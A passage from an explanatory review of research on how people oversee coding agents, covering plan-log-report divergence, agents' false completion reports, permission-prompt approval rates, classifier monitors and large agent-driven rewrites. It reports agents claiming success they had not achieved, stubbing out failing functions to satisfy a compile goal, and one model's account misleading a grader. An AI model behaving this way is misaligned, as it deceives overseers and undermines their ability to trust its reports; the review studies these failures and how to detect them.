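repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

Divergence is the share of the plan's steps that the agent didn't carry out in order. In the invented example, the agent carried out two of the plan's three steps in order, READ and WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Both of the report's steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

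Across the 2,646 sessions where the researchers could extract a plan, divergence averaged 0.357. It was unrelated to whether a developer later changed the agent's code, which fits the earlier evidence that departing from a plan can be sensible. Repair had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7% of the sessions where the researchers could measure it. Repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), so reports tended to resemble the plan most in the sessions where the plan least matched what the agent did.

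Part of that correlation follows from the definitions, though. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so repair can be positive only when there is some divergence. The researchers checked that the lengths of the three records didn't explain the correlation, but that doesn't remove this problem.

The action types are also coarse. Suppose the agent in the invented example had finished by running the database migration. Running a migration and running tests are both EXECUTE actions, so divergence and repair would both fall to zero, even though the tests still hadn't run and the report was still false.

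Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims directly. They had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model judged 67% of those claims to be supported, but the human check found only 36% supported. Agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.185 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support.

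The hand-checked claims are still informative as examples. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request when it had only looked at the results of an automated check.

### False reports that developers caught

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used developers' objections to identify problems in 20,574 real sessions, including many from SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing a successful upload or deployment when the next message showed that it had failed. That figure is a share of the episodes with objections, not of all sessions or reports, and it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

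Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of messages, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. That might mean agents are improving faster at the work than at describing it. But when Tang and colleagues analyzed code editor and terminal sessions separately, the growth in misreporting's share wasn't statistically significant in either group. Some of the overall rise could be due to an increase in the number of terminal sessions, where misreporting is more common.

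Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, followed up the SWE-chat cases in which an agent admitted, after a challenge, that its report had been wrong. Such admissions are weak evidence by themselves. In Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, the argument is that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything, and a model may well apologise to a user who is mistaken. Yang and colleagues used the admissions only to find cases, then compared each disputed claim with the session's records. The records couldn't settle 56 of the 395 claims. The other 339 fell into eleven types, which the researchers grouped into four categories:

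| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed and it had pushed its changes, but it had pushed them to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" from a line of output that showed only that a code checker had run. |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why an app was silent as the established cause. |
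| Evidence about something else | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check concerned the previous version. |

The most common of the eleven types was reporting a job as complete when a required part was missing, which accounted for 110 claims. Some claims fit more than one type.

In many of these cases the agent had done the work it described. The 225 tests passed and the push succeeded, but together they didn't establish that the job was finished. This problem is broader than strict overclaiming and harder to catch, because a reader who only checks that each reported action appears in the log will find that it does.

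Yang and colleagues also took a separate sample of 435 reports, one per session, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Of those, 100 contained two or more. They caution that this figure describes their sample and doesn't estimate the rate across SWE-chat. It is still the most direct evidence on ordinary reports, because nobody chose these sessions for having gone wrong. It doesn't independently confirm the other findings, since all three research teams used SWE-chat, whose contributors are early adopters working on public code.

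When a developer challenged a false claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). For most people that is only a nuisance. These figures exclude false claims that nobody challenged, which could do far more harm.

### What the newest models' developers have found

With each major model, AI companies publish a system card that describes how they tested it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

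Anthropic reports progress, describing Claude Opus 4.8 as much less likely than any earlier model to fail to report flawed code.

Yet in OverclaimBench, the newer Opus 5 misled the user in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. The two findings concern different models, and pointing out flawed code is a different task from admitting to skipping part of a long, tedious review. Progress on one kind of false report may therefore not carry over to another.

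OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the pressure to appear finished exists throughout training, so a narrow correction can't remove it. They didn't test this, but it would explain why agents overclaimed on jobs they could have completed.

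There is less evidence on the models released since then. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but the pressure came from instructions to assert something false. The agents in OverclaimBench overclaimed without such instructions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports quick, tentative tests in which Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat on very few tasks. When an automated grader flagged cheating, the model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be malfunctioning. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in that account differed from those in the model's code. peralice was looking for cheating and was still nearly misled, so a developer skimming the same account would have been unlikely to notice the discrepancy. peralice provisionally estimates that Fable 5.2 overclaims about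 as much as Opus 5.5.

### Detecting a false report before the agent writes it

A false report might be detectable from the log or from the model itself. Yang and colleagues tested detection from the log by giving GPT-6 Astra each report, the records behind it and a set of checks based on their categories. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. With only a one-line request to find such claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The same team wrote the checks and labelled the claims, which may have raised GPT-6 Astra's score.

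Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, looked inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, and these sometimes contain information that doesn't appear in what it writes. Their system works in four steps:

1. At each step of the task, it records these numbers from one layer of the model.
2. It combines the numbers from the first step, the last few steps and the current step.
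3. A simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses them to estimate the risk that the agent will falsely report success.
4. If the risk exceeds 50%, the harness prompts the agent to check whether its evidence supports its progress. It makes the same check on the final report before the user sees it.

The classifier assigned a higher risk to a run with a false report of success than to a run without one 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The better of two language models that read the runs did so 83% to 84% of the time, but both are weak by current standards. The classifier often already assigned the higher risk partway through the task, before the agent had written any report.

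With a neutral prompt, the corrections cut false reports from 73.6% to 16.4% of runs for Qwen3-8B, and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. Simply instructing the agent to report failures and limitations achieved much of that reduction, lowering the rates to 33.1% and 37.7%. Combining the two lowered them to 9.8% and 14.0%.

All the models tested were small, and every false report came from a task that the researchers had made impossible, for example by removing a file the agent needed. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise an agent in difficulty. The agents in OverclaimBench faced no such obstacle and just stopped reading, which might look different inside the model. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't give to users of products such as Codex or Claude Code.

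## Which levels do people watch?

A false report does less damage if the person has also read the plan, the code or the commands. Most of the evidence on what people look at comes from programmers, and much of it comes from one company's records of how people use its own coding agent.

People keep most of the high-level decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each, and attribute them to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The agent took about ten actions for each message from a user.

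Those averages don't show whether people kept the decisions they cared about. For example, if an agent chose a seven-day cleanup period for the Trash folder without asking, that choice would count among the 30% of planning decisions that agents make.

### People reject many plans and hardly any commands

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see. People probably do read plans and click through prompts, but these two percentages are poor evidence for it.

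Rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it. Someone may reject a good plan because reading it made them realise they wanted something else, or because they'd like one more test. At a permission prompt, the user decides only whether one command may run, and most commands are harmless. If 3% of prompts deserve a refusal, a user who judges every prompt correctly would approve 97% of them. So would one who refuses 3% at random, but that user would stop only about 3% of the commands that should be refused.

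Users' settings reveal more about what they watch. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python command allows nearly anything, because a Python script can delete files or send data to a server. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. These users had decided before the agent proposed any commands that they would not look at many of them.

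### How often people catch a dangerous command

Measuring attention requires knowing which commands people should have refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, without the command ever running. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier that reviews tool calls in auto mode.

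The published totals are enough to work out the full overlap:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89.0%. The classifier missed only 6 of the commands that people caught, so together they caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding human review of every command to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught by just over half a percentage point.

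People were also worse than usual at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). At their average rate, they would have caught about 16. Perhaps the features that led the classifier to allow a command also made it look harmless to people. Their mistakes overlapped with the classifier's, which made human review less useful as a second check.

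Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start. But older research would predict a decline. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier work showing that few people pay attention to or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app.

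The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose terminal is connected to a live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The commands were all clearly dangerous, so the experiment didn't test harmless-looking edits based on a misreading of the requirements.

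Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An action that had serious consequences and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the users chose their own mode. People working on riskier systems may have been more likely to keep manual approval, which would make it look worse than it is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

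### What a permission prompt doesn't show

User review can fail because people aren't paying attention, but also because the prompt doesn't show them what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was on in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

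Even a careful reader can't judge a command like that from the prompt. The command `npm run db:migrate` also doesn't show which database it will change. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* says that the information needed to judge an action "may not be located in the action".

Fatigue does not seem to be the whole problem, because showing people fewer prompts did not help in one study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about broad categories of consequence. Users saw fewer prompts for overreaching actions than under a standard design, in which people approved actions as they came up, but they approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that agents carried out under the rules, users had approved 133 when prompted.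 The rules also blocked less overreach than the standard design.

This is partly because participants put off the decision in 114 of their 140 rules, mostly by choosing "ask". Writing the rules may also have made people feel protected, though that is a guess. Either way, the number of prompts can't be the only thing that matters.

Treating approvals as a record of what people want is risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learned from past approvals could therefore become more permissive because its user was tired.

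### Experienced users approve automatically but interrupt more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code records from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

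Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, since a person who has stopped paying attention has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people discovering the setting. An interruption also shows only that the person was paying attention at that moment. For an uninterrupted turn, the figures don't show whether someone watched and was happy with it or nobody watched.

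The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch easily. Few people will watch tool calls for 45 minutes, though, and the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

People interrupted most often to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Agents also stopped on their own, and they asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These stops outnumbered human interruptions. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in 11% to ask for approval for an action. So an agent's questions often bring people back to decisions about the plan, where they seem readier to engage.

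An agent that asks more questions doesn't necessarily ask the right ones. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A model also classified all these stops and interruptions.

People are also involved in a smaller share of the steps in more complex work. Among agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving people when they didn't. Approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, so people see the smallest share of lower-level decisions on the tasks that have the most of them.

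### Developers who read the code may still not read the commands

We can't tell from usage records whether people who skip prompts make up for it by reading the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers on how carefully they reviewed agents' code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The types ranged from reading secret files to running destructive commands.

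Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of code changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without careful review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that developers who inspect diffs are more thorough in general.

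Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could physically hurt someone, also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

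Approving without close review can be reasonable. A developer who has seen `npm test` many times doesn't need to study it. The answers are also self-reports, and people can't report accurately on every prompt they barely noticed.

More developers step in over purpose and requirements than over safety. In the survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may just be rarer, but a developer who isn't studying the commands can also notice a misunderstanding more easily, because they know what they asked for.

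For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents. Several checked the plan instead of the work, and one said of the agent's steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, perhaps because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

After the agent finished, many developers relied on test results or skimmed the changes. Both save a lot of effort. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for good tests. But another read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. People were far more relaxed about prototypes.

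These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft. Agents now handle longer tasks, which makes it harder to read everything. In the later Waypoint study, agents often broke commitments made in an ordinary plan mode, so the developers' trust in plans was somewhat optimistic.

Much less evidence of this kind comes from outside software. Anthropic notes that code is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. In law or medicine, checking an agent's output may take the same expertise as producing it. People in those fields might read the output more carefully because they have no test suite, or check it less because checking takes more effort.

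### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

People worried about supervising machines long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator was responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that automation could expand the problems with the operator's role rather than eliminate them.

Better automation ironically makes the operator's remaining contribution more important, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains in a response to the paper. The computer takes the routine work and leaves the person with the cases it can't handle. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's point that taking away the easy parts of a task can also make the difficult parts more difficult. An operator who only monitors the plant has fewer chances to learn how it behaves than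 one who runs it every day, but still has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge's paper, as quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), draws on experiments from around 1950 which suggested that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

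That only loosely fits the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. An operator misses a signal on a quiet display, whereas a permission prompt interrupts people and makes them respond, so the danger is that they respond without reading. The half-hour figure for attention is a better guide to what happens when someone tries to watch a long turn in automatic approval.

Developers also have an advantage over plant operators, because most software work can wait. A developer can stop the agent, read the log the next morning and take an hour to understand a bug. An operator may not have that time if a tank is overheating. Taking over is therefore less urgent for developers, but they still need the skill to do it. Wu and colleagues also take from Bainbridge the point that as failures become rarer, people get less practice at catching them. More reliable agents could leave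 people less able to deal with the mistakes that still occur.

*The ironies of human factors* objects to Bainbridge's argument, which can make people sound like the weak part of the system. It argues that differences in how people act are also an asset, and that many common safety measures wouldn't work without those differences. A developer who opens a file on a hunch, when no procedure requires it, might find a problem that no classifier was built to detect.

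### Whether people still understand the work they delegate

Bainbridge's claim about skill is testable, and several experiments now compare people who write code with people who get an AI to write it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers complete two tasks with a programming library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the available points, though the paper reports 17%. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

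The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that the group without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. Supervising an agent depends on this skill, since a developer needs to debug when the agent gets stuck.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything scored 39% on average and finished in 19.5 minutes. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They scored 86% and took 24 minutes. With groups this small, the difference could easily reflect who these people were, but it does suggest that people can delegate the writing and still understand the code.

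That experiment tested learning with a chat assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understood a program that an agent had written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

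The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it behaved. With the agent, beginners produced programs as good as the experts' but understood them less well, so a program's quality no longer indicated how much its maker knew.

The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, because they started from better programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting program, the agent users did worse.

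Reading the agent's changes may have improved students' understanding. The seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them automatically by sending the next prompt. These groups were small, and the first had known more about web programming to begin with. Even the first group scored below the chatbot group's average. Students knew that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it.

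Both studies used models that are now old, but a better model might not help, since it would leave the person with even less to do. Neither study measured whether people with a weaker understanding of the code miss more mistakes in it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The experimenter then planted errors in all three pieces and asked the person to find them.

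| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Using the assistant cut the average time to write the code from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. People then spent an extra 30 seconds looking for errors but found fewer. Many developers would accept that tradeoff for a short, unimportant function.

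The trade could be much worse when an agent does the work. Here people had written the prompts, fitted the code into place and made sure it passed tests, all within about the previous hour. A developer who approves an agent's plan and then skims changes to 34 files has done much less of this, and may be closer to the bottom row of the table. No experiment here followed professionals through months of work on a large system, where the gap could grow as they forget the code or shrink as they get to know it.

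Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Developers may be able to understand a system without writing or reading every line. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking to a loss of understanding, but also finds that shared team conventions can give developers another way to understand the code. For example, if a team requires all code to fetch bookmarks through one shared module, a developer knows where to check that deleted bookmarks stay hidden, even if an agent wrote that module. This works only as long as the agent follows the convention, and the agent in the Waypoint study barely used the shared module it had created.

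## How good is work delegated at the level of goals?

People who don't read an agent's code or commands can still get good software. In 2026, a few teams had agents write far more code than anyone could read in the time available, then shipped it in widely used products. Two of the best-documented cases were rewrites of programs that already worked, which probably made them easier to delegate than most jobs of that size.

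### Bun: 535,000 lines in eleven days

Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been making it crash. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and the move took 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

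The goal fits in one sentence, but Sumner's instructions were much more detailed. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude saved the answers as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which the Zig code left implicit. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448.

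Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each change, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and editing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a folder ran commands that set aside or discarded each other's changes, so he banned those commands. Later he wanted all the code to compile, and some agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which met the literal request but defeated its purpose. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of comments to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

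The main check was Bun's existing tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on every platform. He confirmed that the tests were really running and that the agents hadn't deleted or skipped any. He also read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences.

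Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation. Sumner says Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

### What a million checks missed

The rewrite also broke 19 things that the team knows of and has since fixed. Most broke because code that looks the same in both languages behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig updated a list and checked the result. The matching line of Rust is left out of the version that users get, so the list was updated in the developers' debugging version but not for users.

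Another regression resembles the cleanup period in the Trash folder example. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the Zig code set the size of each block by a rule. The Rust code used 64 instead, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but nobody replaced it. The maximum number of filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. The smaller blocks also exposed an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig version.

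The rule was in the old source code, so no one had to guess this number or ask about it. The agent flagged the gap, but in a comment among about a million new lines.

### GitHub's piecemeal rewrite

GitHub rewrote the harness behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the engineer Stephen Toub led most of the work, with a team supporting him. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version runs at least three times as fast as the old one.

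Sumner replaced everything at once, but Toub ported one component at a time into the product the team was already shipping. The team put out 135 releases during the port, so a fault in a new component could show up while most of the old program was still in place.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated testing and human review among the project's methods. It counts 128 pull requests, an average of at least 6,250 lines each, which is a lot to review closely. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. He also objects to headlines that credited Toub alone, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software.

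### How much time the agents saved

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the Bun rewrite. The agents would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Toub estimates his bill at about $120,000, plus roughly three weeks of his time, for a job he thinks would once have taken a team a year or two.

These are the engineers' own estimates, and nobody did either rewrite by hand for comparison. The estimates could be too low, because colleagues often keep adding features to the old version during a rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how this can stretch a planned nine months to more than two years. Agents largely avoid this problem by finishing sooner. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) quotes Toub as saying that the rest of the team kept expanding the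 software throughout the rewrite.

But Bun's 11 days only cover the work up to when Sumner merged the code. The 19 regressions, 11 rounds of automated security review and a good deal of tidying up came afterwards. Almost two months after the merge, the new version was still available only as a preview, and about 4% of its code was in sections where Rust's compiler doesn't enforce its usual memory rules.

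The time saved is also partly hypothetical, because Sumner says his team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise says that a rewrite of this size wasn't feasible before agents. Both companies gained better software that they would otherwise have gone without, rather than a year of engineers' time.

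### Does the old program supply the missing specification?

Engineer's Codex attributes the success of these rewrites to the existing program acting as a specification. New software is harder because often nobody can say in advance how it should behave, so teams find out by trial and error. Agents rewriting a program can still miss its hidden behaviour.

The Bun rewrite fits this explanation well. When an agent needed to know what a command should do in some odd case, it could look at what the Zig version did, whereas an agent building a Trash folder has no earlier version that shows what the cleanup period should be. The tests specified less than the program itself did, since they covered only behaviour that somebody had thought to check. The 19 regressions were differences between the two programs that no test caught.

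But the old program didn't specify everything. It had no rules for agents sharing a folder, and it didn't rule out empty functions as a step towards code that compiles. Sumner also had to decide how closely the Rust should follow the Zig. He chose a nearly line-by-line translation so that his team could still understand the code, a requirement Bun's tests don't cover.

FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, provides some evidence on whether agents need an old program to work from. Each of its 48 tasks gives an agent the code behind a published computer science paper, without the part that implemented the paper's main contribution. The agent must write a replacement that performs better than the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, with five hours for each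 and no internet access. The agents had nothing to copy, though they may have learned some of the published methods in training. They did have a goal that a computer could measure.

OpenAI went further and used Codex to build a product from an empty repository. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a summary of the company's account, reports about a million lines of code in five months, none written by hand. The team of three engineers, later seven, specified what they wanted and built ways for the agents to get feedback. OpenAI says Codex could read the running app's logs and performance data, restart the app and try out its interface, often in runs of more than six hours.

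This shows that agents can build something large without an earlier program to work from, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so from a goal alone. Each engineer averaged about 3.5 pull requests a day, so people had many chances to say what they wanted as the product took shape. An old program seems to offer an easy way to find out what the new one should do, and people who don't have one must provide that information some other way.

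### Code that works but that a maintainer would reject

Passing tests is also a lower standard than most software projects apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that models with high scores on older coding benchmarks often wrote changes that the people responsible for a project's code wouldn't accept.

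Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For their benchmark, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and the criteria for judging the results, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The grading covers much more than whether the code works:

| Question | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Run tests that the agent hasn't seen. |
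| Does it meet the project's automatic standards? | Run the project's own build and style checks. |
| Are the agent's own tests any use? | Run them on the original code, where they should fail. |
| Did the agent change only what it needed to? | Limit which files it may touch and how many lines it may change. |
| Does the code follow the project's conventions? | Have a language model compare it with criteria the maintainer wrote. |

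Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that fails even one of them. Such a change scores zero. Otherwise, a change's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

One task asks the agent to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. An agent in the Waypoint study made much the same mistake with its shared module.

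Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version of FrontierCode with more emphasis on thoroughness. A thorough agent meets requirements that it should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place, the agent also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
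|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The models' scores are much further apart on the new version of the benchmark, which suggests that the models differ more in handling demanding, loosely specified work than the old scores showed. But the new tasks also involve larger changes, so the wider gap may not be mainly due to how well the models infer what the tasks leave unspecified.

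Maintainers might accept more than half of the agent's changes even though its average score is 49.1%. A change that fails a blocker scores zero and no change can score above 100%, so the share of acceptable changes must be at least as high as the average score. Human contributors would presumably lose marks too. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's model answer differs from the change that the project accepted, in many cases because reviewers found subtle faults in the accepted change.

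Real contributors can also revise their work, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the agent in version 1.1 works alone on a single issue. A maintainer could probably have got the multi-line warnings fixed with one comment, if they had read the code closely enough to notice the problem.

### Measuring damage to documents by undoing each edit

Work outside software rarely comes with tests, so it is hard to measure how well agents do it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) addresses this problem with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A model edits a document and then, in a separate session, follows an instruction to reverse the edit.

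With the accounts of a nonprofit, for instance, the model splits one ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original, so nobody has to write a correct answer for comparison. The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

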